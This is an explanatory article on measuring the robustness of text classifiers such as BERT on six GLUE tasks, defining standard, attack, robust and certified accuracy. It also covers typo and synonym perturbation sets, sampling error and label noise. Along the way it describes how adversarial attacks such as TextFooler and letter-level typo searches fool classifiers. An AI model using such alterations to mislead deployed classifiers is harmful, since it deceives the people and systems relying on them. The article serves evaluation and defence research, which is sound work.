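# Standard, attack and robust accuracy: measuring the robustness of language systems on GLUE tasks

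## The GLUE tasks and the accuracies measured on them

A text classifier is a program that assigns one of a few labels to a piece of text, such as positive or negative for a film review, or spam or not spam for an email. Its robustness is how well its answers stay correct when someone makes small changes to the text that would not mislead a human reader, such as a misspelling. A classifier can be very accurate on ordinary text without being robust. For example, it may label "the movie was miserable" as negative but change the label to positive when two letters are swapped.

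Researchers report more than one accuracy for the same classifier. Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test examples it gets right. Attack accuracy is the share it still gets right after a program has searched for alterations that cause errors. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right under every permitted alteration, and there are usually far too many alterations to check them all. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) defined all three together in a study of typos, using test sentences from a collection called GLUE.

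### The tasks

GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, is a set of nine English sentence-understanding tasks. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, built it from existing datasets because the field had already accepted those as challenging. They added a website that scores a system on each task and averages the results. Little more than a year later, Levy and Bowman (2019) and their co-authors introduced a harder successor, SuperGLUE, because models had passed the scores of non-expert humans on GLUE. These high scores are less of a drawback for robustness work, since a model that starts near 90% accuracy can still show a large drop under attack.

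Robustness tests usually use six of the nine GLUE tasks. The QNLI pair in the table comes from *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), and the other examples come from Hugging Face's online dataset description, *GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation benchmark)*.

| Task | What the model must decide | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
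| SST-2 (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | Is this sentence from a film review positive or negative? | "hide new secretions from the parental units" | negative |
| MRPC (Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus) | Do two sentences from the news mean the same? | "Amrozi accused his brother … of deliberately distorting his evidence" and "Referring to him as only 'the witness', Amrozi accused his brother …" | equivalent |
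| QQP (Quora Question Pairs) | Do two questions from the website Quora mean the same? | "How is the life of a math student?" and "Which level of prepration is enough for the exam jlpt5?" | not duplicate |
| MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference) | Does the first sentence entail the second, contradict it, or neither? | "Conceptually cream skimming has two basic dimensions - product and geography" and "Product and geography are what make cream skimming work" | neutral (neither) |
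| QNLI (Question Natural Language Inference) | Does a sentence from Wikipedia contain the answer to a question? | "Where did Jebe die?" and "… Jebe died on the road back to Samarkand" | yes |
| RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment) | Does the first sentence entail the second? | "No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet" and "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq" | no |

One sentence entails another if anyone who accepts the first should accept the second. MNLI has three possible answers and the other five tasks have two. Unmodified text can still contain accidental misspellings, such as "prepration" in the Quora example.

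The datasets range in size from 2,490 training examples for RTE to 392,702 for MNLI. Jones and colleagues scored their systems on the test sets of SST-2 and MRPC. For the other four tasks they used the public development sets, for which they had the correct labels. These sets include 40,430 question pairs for QQP and 277 sentence pairs for RTE.

The classifier in most of what follows is BERT, a neural network that Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018). They trained it on unlabelled books and Wikipedia articles, largely by hiding some of the words and having the network predict them. To make a classifier for one GLUE task, researchers fine-tune BERT by adding a small output layer and continuing to train all of the network's parameters on that task's labelled examples.

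### Why three tasks drop out

The remaining tasks are CoLA, STS-B and WNLI. Jones and colleagues leave out CoLA and STS-B because of how GLUE scores them.

CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, consists of sentences such as "John made Bill master of himself", and the model must decide whether each is acceptable English. GLUE scores it by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which for a two-way decision is

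$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

where TP and TN count the acceptable and unacceptable sentences that the model labels correctly, FP counts the unacceptable ones it accepts, and FN the acceptable ones it rejects. The counts multiply one another, so the cost of one more mistake depends on how many mistakes of each kind the model has already made. No sentence has a score of its own. Robust accuracy needs one, because it takes the worst result for each sentence separately and then averages.

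STS-B, the Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark, has the same difficulty. The model predicts a similarity score from 1 to 5 for each pair of sentences ("A plane is taking off" and "An air plane is taking off" get 5.0), and GLUE measures how well the predictions as a whole correlate with the human scores. Scoring CoLA by plain accuracy would avoid this difficulty, but the task is to judge whether a sentence is well-formed, and editing the sentence can change the correct answer.

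WNLI is a classification task scored by ordinary accuracy, but it is left out because it is a bad test. Its examples depend on what a pronoun refers to. After "When I pulled the pin out, it had a hole", the model must decide whether it follows that the carrot had a hole. Some sentences in the development set also appear in the training set with the opposite label, so a model that memorises its training data gets them wrong. The test set has only 146 examples, and always giving the more common answer scores 65.1%. As of 2018, every trained system submitted to GLUE had scored below that, and Devlin and colleagues used the constant answer in their own submission. Typos cannot change a constant answer, so on WNLI it would have looked both more accurate and more robust than any of those trained models.

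Other robustness benchmarks use even fewer GLUE tasks. Adversarial GLUE, a collection of ready-made altered sentences, covers five, including SST-2, QQP and RTE, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Adversarial GLUE*.

### The formulas

Write f for the model, x for an input (a sentence or a pair) and y for its correct label. The symbol **1**[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. E stands for the average over examples drawn from the task, which in practice means the average over a test set. Standard accuracy is then

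$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{std}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

In words: give the model each example as it stands, score 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and average.

The other definitions need the perturbation set B(x), which contains all the altered versions of x that the evaluation permits, normally including x itself. For typos, B(x) might hold every version of the sentence with at most one misspelling in each word. Robust accuracy is

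$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\min_{x'\in B(x)}\mathbf{1}[f(x')=y]$$

Robust accuracy is the average, over all examples, of the model's lowest score on any permitted version x′ of each example. Since each score is 0 or 1, the lowest is 1 only if the model is right on every version.

Attack accuracy replaces the minimum by a single altered version. An attack is a procedure a that takes x and returns some member a(x) of B(x), typically after a search for a version that the model gets wrong:

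$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{attack}}(f;a)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbf{1}[f(a(x))=y]$$

Attack accuracy is the model's average score when the attack chooses which version of each example to test it on. The notation includes the attack next to the model on the left because attack accuracy depends on both, and a better search on the same model can produce a lower number. Robust accuracy depends only on the model, the task and the perturbation set.

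Certified accuracy is the share of examples for which someone has a proof that the model is right on every member of B(x). In the same notation, let c(x, y) equal 1 if a given proof method succeeds on the example and 0 if it fails:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{cert}}(f;c)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;c(x,y)$$

A sentence scores 0 if the proof fails, even when the model is right on every version of it and the proof method is too crude to establish this. Jones and colleagues describe certified accuracy as a potentially conservative lower bound on robust accuracy, and attack accuracy as a possibly loose upper bound.

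### The order of the four figures

Under the right conditions the four accuracies always fall in the same order:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{cert}}\;\le\;\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{rob}}\;\le\;\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{attack}}\;\le\;\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{std}}$$

It is enough to check this for each example separately, because if one score is never higher than another on any example, its average is not higher either. A valid proof exists only where the model is right on all of B(x), so an example that scores 1 for certified accuracy also scores 1 for robust accuracy. The robust score is the minimum over B(x), and a(x) is in B(x), so the robust score is at most the attack score. The original x is also in B(x), so the robust score is at most the standard score too.

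The last link, between attack accuracy and standard accuracy, does not follow from the formulas. Suppose the model gets x wrong but gets the attack's altered version right. That example scores 0 for standard accuracy and 1 for attack accuracy. If this happened often enough, attack accuracy would exceed standard accuracy. The link holds if every example the model already gets wrong still counts as wrong under attack. A sensible search for a version the model gets wrong meets this condition without a special rule, because x is already such a version and the search can stop there. A procedure that adds random typos without checking the model's answers may not meet this condition.

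All four figures must also belong to the same model. Defences against typos change the model, and results tables list defended and undefended models side by side. In the main table of Jones and colleagues, the best defended version of BERT has a robust accuracy of 71.3%, averaged over the six tasks, while ordinary BERT has an attack accuracy of 6.6%. The robust accuracy can be over ten times the attack accuracy without contradiction because the two numbers describe different classifiers.

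The perturbation set B(x) must also be the same, except that an attack may search only part of it. Attack accuracy is then still an upper bound on robust accuracy over all of B(x), because anything the attack returns belongs to the set. If the attack leaves the set, for example by replacing words with synonyms when B(x) contains only typos, attack accuracy can fall below robust accuracy. Certified accuracy requires a proof that covers all of B(x). A proof for one typo per sentence establishes nothing about typos in every word, so certified accuracy on the smaller set can exceed robust accuracy on the larger one. B(x) must also contain x itself. If it contained only rewordings, a model could be right on all of them and wrong on the original.

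Finally, the accuracies being compared must be averaged over the same examples. Attacks are slow, so running them on only a sample is tempting. *GenFighter* (2024), a paper on a defence against text attacks, reports clean accuracy (another name for standard accuracy) over the entire test set. An attack accuracy can be compared exactly with that figure only if the attack also covered the entire test set. If the attack covered only a few hundred sentences that happened to be easy, attack accuracy could exceed the standard accuracy on the full set.

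### Ten sentences

For example, a model might get nine of the ten unaltered sentences in a test set right. A search for harmful typos makes it wrong on three of the nine. Checking every permitted version of every sentence shows that typos can make it wrong on five of the nine, including two that the search missed. The model is right on every permitted version of the other four, and a proof method can prove this for three of them.

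| Sentences | Unmodified | After the search | On every permitted version | Proof found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | right | right | right | yes |
| 4 | right | right | right | no |
| 5, 6 | right | right | wrong on at least one | no |
| 7, 8, 9 | right | wrong | wrong on at least one | no |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong on at least one | no |
| Accuracy | 90% (standard) | 60% (attack) | 40% (robust) | 30% (certified) |

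Most evaluations never establish the exact robust accuracy, which is 40% here. Someone who had run just the search and the proof method would know only that it lies between 30% and 60%. With the same model, a better search might find the errors in sentences 5 and 6, lowering the upper bound to 40%, and a better proof method might prove that the model is robust on sentence 4, raising the lower bound to 40%.

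Papers often report an attack success rate as well. This is the share of initially right examples that the attack turns into errors: here three out of nine, or 33.3%. If already wrong examples stay wrong, the two measures are related by

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{attack}}=\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{std}}\times(1-\text{attack success rate})$$

which gives 90% × 2/3 = 60%. Published figures can be checked in this way. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports an attack on BERT with 45 successes and 3 failures, an original accuracy of 48%, an accuracy under attack of 3% and a success rate of 93.75%. The numbers fit a test on 100 examples. The model got 48 right, the attack broke 45 of those (45/48 is 93.75%), and 3 survived. The 52 that were wrong at the start stayed in the count as wrong.

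### The names papers use

Papers use various names for these accuracies, and attack accuracy has the most. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced the widely used TextFooler attack, calls it "after-attack accuracy". *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), a benchmark of defences, and *GenFighter* call it "accuracy under attack", and *RL-ATTACK* (2026) calls it "post-attack accuracy". These variants shouldn't cause confusion, since each contains the word "attack".

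"Adversarial accuracy" is worse, because it has at least two meanings. *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) uses it for after-attack accuracy, while *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) uses it for 100 minus the attack success rate. For the ten sentences, the first meaning gives 60%. The second gives 66.7% if the success rate is three out of the nine sentences the model originally got right, or 70% if it is three out of all ten. Neither of these last two figures counts sentence 10 as an error, although the model got it wrong before the attack. The effect can be much larger. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* also scores models by one minus the success rate, and a RoBERTa model (a relative of BERT) gets a perfect 1.0 with an accuracy of 35%, because the attack changed none of its correct answers.

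"Robust accuracy" often means attack accuracy. This confusion matters most, because attack accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. The usage is common in work on images, even among careful authors. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, correctly define robust accuracy as the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change. They explain that computing it is intractable and that an attack yields only an upper bound. Yet they then write that stronger attacks result in "a lower reported robust accuracy", although true robust accuracy cannot depend on the strength of the attack.

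A column's name is weak evidence of which accuracy it reports, and the description of the method is much better. If the method is a search algorithm with a limit on its steps, or if the table lists the average number of queries to the model, the figure is an attack accuracy whatever its heading. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* points out that a smaller query budget gives a higher adversarial accuracy, as expected of an upper bound from a search. If the method tests every member of the perturbation set, the figure is robust accuracy, even if the paper calls the procedure an attack. For example, the "worst-case attack" of Jones and colleagues is an exhaustive check, so its attack accuracy equals the robust accuracy. Words such as "verified", "certificate" or "bound" suggest certified accuracy, provided that there is a proof for each example.

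Some papers report measures other than standard, attack or robust accuracy. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), a study of compressed language models, measures "adversarial robustness" on SST-2, QQP and MNLI as the drop in accuracy between the ordinary GLUE sentences and AdvGLUE++, a published set of altered ones. The study neither searches for alterations that fool the model under test nor checks the rest of the perturbation set. Accuracy on such a fixed set may be well above the same model's accuracy under a new attack.

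## Standard accuracy: the unmodified test set

Standard accuracy takes the least computation of the four figures, since the model answers each example only once. Its usefulness depends mostly on which examples are tested, because a model can memorise its training examples.

### Training, development and test sets

GLUE therefore splits each task's examples into three sets. Researchers fit the model on the training set, use the development set (or validation set) to choose settings such as the length of training, and score the finished model on the test set. GLUE distributes the test sentences without their labels, so a team gets its test score by uploading its model's answers to the GLUE website. Wang and colleagues allowed each user two submissions a day, because with unlimited submissions a team could tune its model to the test set by trial and error.

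*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) lists the test sizes below, and *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) lists the training sizes for every task except MRPC. MRPC's training size and the development sizes not already given come from *Layer-Aware Influence for Online Data Valuation Estimation* (2025) and *ElaLoRA* (2025).

| Task | Training | Development | Test |
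|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 67,349 | 872 | 1,821 |
| MRPC | 3,668 | 408 | 1,725 |
| QQP | 363,846 | 40,430 | 390,965 |
| MNLI | 392,702 | about 20,000 | 19,643 |
| QNLI | 104,743 | 5,463 | 5,463 |
| RTE | 2,490 | 277 | 3,000 |

Hidden labels are useful for a leaderboard, but they make robustness research harder. Researchers need the correct label to check whether a changed answer is an error. An attack may also try hundreds of altered versions of a sentence, and the website scores only the official test examples. Robustness papers therefore often report results on the development sets, whose labels are public, as Jones and colleagues did for four of their six tasks. Other researchers do the same for convenience. *EmbBERT* (2025), a paper on very small language models, uses the GLUE development set as its test set throughout.

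The drawback is that the development set can no longer safely be used to choose settings. Suppose a team tries ten settings that are all equally good and reports the best score on RTE's 277 development examples. If the ten scores varied independently, the best one would overstate the system's accuracy by about 4 points. Scores on the same examples tend to rise and fall together, so the real bias would be smaller. To avoid this bias, a team can choose settings on held-out training data. Jones and colleagues held back 20% of the training data for this, then retrained on all of it with the chosen settings. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) holds back 5%.

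### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, and another sample of the same size would give a somewhat different score. For a model that gets a share p of n examples right, the usual 95% margin is

$$\text{margin}=1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

BERT scored 71.1% on RTE by answering 197 of 277 examples correctly. The formula gives a margin of 1.96 × √(0.711 × 0.289 / 277) = 0.053, or 5.3 percentage points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 76%. QQP has 40,430 examples, so its margin is only 0.3 points. The next table applies the formula to all six of BERT's scores in Jones and colleagues' study, assuming that they used both halves of MNLI's development set. With only one half, MNLI's margin would be 0.7 points.

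| Task | Examples scored | BERT's standard accuracy | 95% margin (points) | Share of the average's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 93.8% | 1.1 | 4% |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 87.7% | 1.5 | 7% |
| QQP | 40,430 | 91.3% | 0.3 | under 1% |
| MNLI | about 20,000 | 84.6% | 0.5 | 1% |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 88.6% | 0.8 | 2% |
| RTE | 277 | 71.1% | 5.3 | 86% |

The last column shows the effect of taking a plain average over tasks, as the GLUE leaderboard does. Each task gets a sixth of the weight regardless of its size, so one RTE example moves the average as much as 146 QQP examples. The margin on the average is one sixth of the square root of the summed squares of the six margins, which comes to 1.0 point. Without RTE, the average of the other five tasks has a margin of 0.4. Pooling all the examples would also reduce the noise, but QQP would then have more than half the weight. It is better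 to look at the tasks individually and to be skeptical of a small gain in the average that comes mostly from RTE.

### Comparing two systems on the same examples

These margins are too wide for comparing two systems. Jones and colleagues also trained a version of BERT on extra copies of the data containing random typos. It scored 63.5% on RTE, with 176 right answers to ordinary BERT's 197. If each system had been tested on its own random set of 277 examples, the margin on the difference would be √(5.3² + 5.7²) = 7.8 points, and chance could explain the actual difference of 7.6 points.

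But both systems answered the same 277 examples. Where both are right or both are wrong, the example adds nothing to the difference, however hard or easy it is. McNemar's test, the standard one for comparing classifiers in this way according to Card and colleagues, uses only the disagreements. Let b be the number of examples that only the first system gets right, and c the number that only the second gets right:

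$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Here b − c is 21. If the two systems disagreed on 61 examples, 41 one way and 20 the other, the value would be 7.2 and the difference would be significant. With 121 disagreements, 71 against 50, the value would be 3.6 and the test would be inconclusive. Each system's accuracy is the same in both scenarios, so readers can't judge the difference from the accuracies alone. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the precision gained by pairing "free" because it requires no extra test examples.

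Even a paired test cannot reliably detect very small differences. Card and colleagues estimated how large an improvement over the best existing system must be for a paired test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Their estimate was 1.62 points for MRPC's test set, where the improvements claimed in papers averaged 0.63 points, and 0.11 points for QQP's test set.

Current language models add another source of noise, because many of them sample their answers randomly and can answer the same question differently on a second run. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this "prediction noise" from the "data noise" that comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over repeated answers reduces only the prediction noise. On a programming test with 164 questions, Wang calculates that two models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison of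 single answers to distinguish them. Pairing and averaging together reduce this to between 2 and 4 points. The common practice of rerunning a model on the same questions and reporting the spread measures only prediction noise, as does reporting the spread across several fine-tunings of BERT from different random starting points.

### Wrong labels and give-away cues

More examples would not help with wrong labels. If a share e of the labels in a two-way task is wrong, and the model's mistakes have nothing to do with the labelling mistakes, a model with true accuracy a will score

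$$a(1-e)+(1-a)e$$

If 5% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%, and a model that classifies 97% of sentences correctly scores 92.3%. A mislabelled sentence that the model classifies correctly also lowers its robust and certified accuracy, because both require the model's answer on the original sentence to match the official label.

The evidence on how many GLUE labels are doubtful is indirect. Wang, Xu and colleagues hired people to check altered GLUE sentences, accepting anyone who matched the official label on 85% of 20 unaltered ones. That threshold allows for careless workers as well as bad labels. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, wrote new entailment questions in the style of MNLI with the help of two language models, and kept only those on which human volunteers agreed with the intended label. Mistral Large 3 scored 80.7% on MNLI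 and 98.2% on the new questions, and Grok 4.7 scored 71.8% and 98.2%. Disputed labels in MNLI probably account for some of the gap, but the new questions may also be easier.

A model can also get the official answer for a bad reason. People wrote MNLI's second sentences to fit a given label, and their contradictions often contain words such as "not" or "never". Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple classifier on only the words of the second sentence, and it got 54.3% on MNLI, where guessing gets 33.3%. When they deleted every noun from the test sentences, a fine-tuned RoBERTa fell from 87.8% to 72.8% on MNLI, still far above guessing, although a human reader can no longer answer many of these items. On RTE the same deletion took it from 70.8% to 54.0%, close to guessing, so the problem is much worse in some tasks than in others. An early release of QNLI also let models solve an easier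 task than the intended one, and Wang and colleagues replaced it.

The models may still be able to draw the inference. All eight language models in the 2026 study scored between 93% and 98% on new questions written to avoid the best-known cues. But a model can do well on MNLI either by reasoning or by spotting negation words, and the score does not distinguish between the two.

### Saturation and leaked test items

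By May 2020 the best score on each of the six tasks was between 91.0% and 97.5%, according to Card and colleagues. The best model on SST-2 got about 51 of 1,821 sentences wrong, though some of those may have been mislabelled. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, count a benchmark as saturated once a model reaches 80%, a threshold all six GLUE tasks had passed by 2020. They found that 27 of 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used for their models were saturated, and that the companies tended to drop a benchmark after scoring highly on it.

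MNLI now does little to distinguish between models. In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested two sizes of OLMo 3, an open language model, without training either on the task. The version with 7 billion parameters scored 88.8% and the one with 32 billion scored 89.3%. On ANLI, a set of entailment questions that people wrote to fool models, they scored 51.4% and 61.6%. A low MNLI score is not very informative either. Muse Glimmer 30B scored only 67.2%, largely because it gave the same answer to 63% of the questions.

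Test items may also have been in a language model's training data. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that roughly 2% to 50% of GLUE test inputs, depending on the task, appear in the web corpus C4. In *Infini-gram mini* (2025), Xu, Liu and colleagues searched 46 terabytes of mostly web text for exact 50-character stretches of benchmark items. They found matches for up to 40% of SQuAD, the question-answering dataset from which QNLI comes. SQuAD's passages are Wikipedia text, though, so many of these matches may be copies of the articles and not of the test. BERT, the main model in these studies, was also trained on Wikipedia, so it had this kind of exposure too.

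It matters whether the training data contain only a sentence from an item or the whole item with its answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the training text of OLMo 2, the previous version of OLMo, for sequences of 13 words. They found the first sentence of 21% of MNLI items and 24% of RTE items. Long second sentences were much rarer, with 18 of 448 found in MNLI and 3 of 25 in RTE. Complete items therefore seem to be uncommon in that corpus, although an exact search misses reworded or reformatted copies. They also found that models had no consistent advantage on damaged sentences when the text was in the training data. This is decent evidence that memorisation doesn't explain the scores on damaged text. It doesn't show how much exposure raises the score on intact text. Development sets are more exposed here because their answers are public.

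### High accuracy without robustness

Even a clean and precise standard accuracy poorly predicts how a model will do on altered text. Wang, Xu and colleagues tested six pre-trained models on GLUE and on AdvGLUE, their fixed set of altered GLUE items. ELECTRA had the highest GLUE average at 93.16, ahead of RoBERTa at 91.44, but on AdvGLUE it scored 41.69 and RoBERTa scored 50.21. BERT came last on both. The other five models were within 3 points of one another on GLUE but spread over 19 points on AdvGLUE.

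The order of systems by standard accuracy can reverse completely under attack. In Jones and colleagues' study, ordinary BERT averaged 86.2% on unmodified text, BERT trained with random typos 83.1%, and BERT behind a spelling corrector 78.2%. Under attack they scored 6.6%, 12.2% and 35.3%. This comparison is a little unfair as evidence, because two of the three systems had defences that lowered their standard accuracy. The reversal between ELECTRA and RoBERTa is stronger evidence, because neither had such a defence.

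### New examples like the old ones

Standard accuracy estimates, within its margin of error, how often a model will be right on new examples from the same source as the test set, labelled in the same way. BERT's 93.8% on SST-2 means it should agree with the official label on about 94 of every 100 new sentences from the same kind of film review. The estimate is valid only if nobody trained or tuned the model on the test examples.

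Standard accuracy also depends on the source of the data staying the same, which can easily fail. QQP's test set, for example, has a different mix of duplicate and non-duplicate questions from its training set. One of the simple models that Wang and colleagues trained in 2018 scored 85.3% on QQP's development set and 81.7% on its test set. No one had altered the questions, yet the drop is about ten times the sampling margin.

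## The perturbation set: which changes to a sentence are allowed

Attack accuracy and robust accuracy both depend on the perturbation set B(x). In Jones and colleagues' study, ordinary BERT averaged 6.6% under an attack that could put a typo in every word, and 15.7% under a similar attack that could only shuffle the letters inside each word. Each figure measures BERT's robustness only to the changes that the attack allowed.

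### Counting the typos

In the main experiments, the attacker may edit every word of the sentence independently, but only once per word. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one letter, or swaps two neighbouring letters, and must leave the word's first and last letters unchanged. For example, "the movie was miserable" can become "thae mvie wis misreable", but not "th movie as miserable", because that deletes the last letter of "the" and the first letter of "was".

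It is possible to count this set exactly. Take a word with n inner letters (at least one), with no letter doubled. Its permitted forms are:

| Change | Number of forms |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Delete an inner letter | n |
| Swap two neighbouring inner letters | n − 1 |
| Replace an inner letter with one of the 25 others | 25n |
| Insert a letter | 25n + 26 |

The last row counts insertions. Any of 26 letters can go into any of n + 1 gaps, which makes 26(n + 1). But n of the results are duplicates, one for each inner letter, because putting a second "o" before the "o" of "movie", for example, gives the same result as putting it after. The rows add up to 52n + 26.

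"The" and "was" have one inner letter each and therefore 78 forms. "Movie" has three inner letters and 182 forms, and "miserable" has seven and 390. Any form of one word can appear with any form of the others, so the numbers multiply:

$$78\times182\times78\times390=431{,}842{,}320$$

Each additional five-letter word multiplies the number of possible versions of a sentence by 182, so a sentence of twenty such words has about 10^45 versions. The average for SST-2 is about 10^97. A sentence would need 43 such words to reach that number, so the longest reviews probably account for most of the average.

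A common way to shrink the set is to let the attacker alter at most b words. For the same four-word sentence, the totals are:

| Words the attacker may alter | Versions |
|---|---|
| At most 1 | 725 |
| At most 2 | 164,843 |
| At most 3 | 14,387,359 |
| All 4 | 431,842,320 |

For the four-word sentence, about 97% of the full perturbation set consists of sentences with a typo in all four words. On SST-2, allowing typos in at most two words per sentence reduces the average size of the set from 10^97 to 5 million.

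The size of a perturbation set is a poor guide to how hard it is to withstand, though. One misclassified version is enough to make a sentence count as wrong, even if the model classifies the other 10^97 correctly. Jones and colleagues found that the robust accuracy of the best defended version of BERT was as low when only four words could be altered as when every word could.

### Shuffled letters, similar words and paraphrases

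If the attacker may put the inner letters in any order, "perturbation" can become "peabreuottin" but not "repturbation". A word with n different inner letters has n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), so "the movie was miserable" has only 1 × 6 × 1 × 5,040 = 30,240 versions. The single word "perturbation" has 907,200 reorderings, compared with 546 forms under the typo rule. Neither set contains the other, so robustness to one does not guarantee robustness to the other.

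Other sets allow whole words to be replaced. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) gave each word a list of up to eight replacements. They chose these using word vectors, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together, which had been adjusted to push opposites apart. They then used a language model to rule out replacements that made the text much less probable. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews that can run to hundreds of words, the median review had 10^31 permitted versions and the review with the most had 10^271. One normally trained model correctly labelled a review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but labelled it positive when "discovered" replaced "found".

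Tasks with two sentences also need a rule about which sentence the attacker may change. On SNLI, an entailment dataset similar to MNLI, Jia and colleagues allowed changes only to the second sentence.

Jia and colleagues also fixed every list of permitted replacements in advance, based on the original sentence. In the earlier attack they built on, the permitted replacements depended on the changes already made, and the attacker could replace a replacement. Meanings drift quickly this way. When they followed chains of neighbours through a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122 ended up in a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

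Paraphrases and added sentences are harder to define as a set. A paraphrase can change a sentence's length and word order, so the possibilities cannot be counted by multiplying the number of choices for each word. In practice, the set of allowed paraphrases tends to be whatever a particular paraphrasing program can produce.

### Changes that alter the right answer

Attack and robust accuracy score every altered sentence against the original label, which assumes that the alteration hasn't changed the right answer. For typos, Jones and colleagues support the rule about outer letters with psychological studies of how people read misspelled words, and the assumption is plausible for "mvie" or "misreable". But a single permitted change can also produce a different word, turning "warm" into "worm" or "love" into "lose".

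Readers will often guess the intended word from context, as they would with "a worm film" in a review. But context doesn't help when "a gripping drama" becomes "a griping drama", which sounds like a complaint, or when "she bought the wine" becomes "she brought the wine" in a paraphrase task. As written, the rule would also let 1945 become 1495.

Such cases limit the robust accuracy that any classifier can achieve. Suppose a test set contains "a gripping drama", labelled positive, and "a griping drama", labelled negative, and each is a permitted version of the other. A model must label both sentences positive to be robust on the first and both negative to be robust on the second, so no model can reach 100% robust accuracy on this test set.

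Word substitutions have this problem too, and probably more often. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) includes ten randomly chosen attempts to fool a BERT model trained on film reviews, using TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with supposed synonyms. Nine succeeded. In one, "hardly memorable" became "just memorable". In another, "beautifully articulated portrayals" became "terribly jointed portrayals", and BERT changed its answer from positive to negative. A human reader might well do the same, but the evaluation counts BERT's new answer as an error.

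### How people read the altered sentences

*Is BERT Really Robust?*, which introduced TextFooler, tested whether people give the original and altered texts the same label. Two native speakers labelled a shuffled mix of both, based on 100 sentences per task. The labels for the two versions agreed 92% of the time on film reviews and 85% on SNLI.

Morris and colleagues instead tested whether the changes preserved meaning. For each attack and dataset, they took 100 alterations that had fooled the model and collected ten ratings of each from paid online workers. The workers saw both versions with the differences highlighted, and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and an older attack, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70. Both fell short of 4 ("agree"), the minimum the researchers had proposed.

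These results are compatible, because a sentence can lose much of its meaning without changing its label. TextFooler turned a "romantic ride" into a "sappy motorbike", which changes the meaning but may not change the review's label. Only the label matters in a classification task, so low ratings for meaning overstate the problem.

The same caution applies to the most dramatic figure in this literature. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, concluded that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning. Nobody rated whole altered texts to get this number. Workers rated individual word swaps from 1 to 7, with 100 swaps per attack shown in a short stretch of context, and only 24% of TextFooler's swaps scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"). The researchers then estimated the share of acceptable attacks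 as

$$\sum_i p(i)\,q^i$$

where p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words and q is the share of acceptable swaps. With q = 0.24, an attack that changes three words has a 1.4% chance of being acceptable. This treats the swaps in a sentence as independent, which Hauser and colleagues admit is false, although they argue that the true share is probably even lower. The ratings of single swaps are solid evidence that many "synonyms" are bad. I-don't-agree votes on single words say much less about how often the label of a whole review changes.

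In the largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) measured label changes directly. They ran nine word-substitution attacks on sentiment classifiers and showed the altered texts to 378 people. In the part of the survey about labels, each person judged five altered and five unaltered texts without seeing the other version. Readers gave 71.9% of the altered texts their original label. They also disagreed with the official label on 11% of the unaltered texts, so the alterations account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement on the altered texts.

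Two smaller checks gave different results. *TF-Attack* (2024), which introduced an attack on large language models, had ten online workers judge a sample of its altered reviews. They were only 6 points less accurate than on the originals. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) trained a paraphrasing program to fool a classifier of financial sentences, and found that barely more than half of the paraphrases that fooled it kept their original label.

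| Study | Altered texts | Given the original label | Unaltered texts given the official label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | TextFooler, reviews | 85.9% | 88.8% |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | PWWS, reviews | 74.8% | 88.8% |
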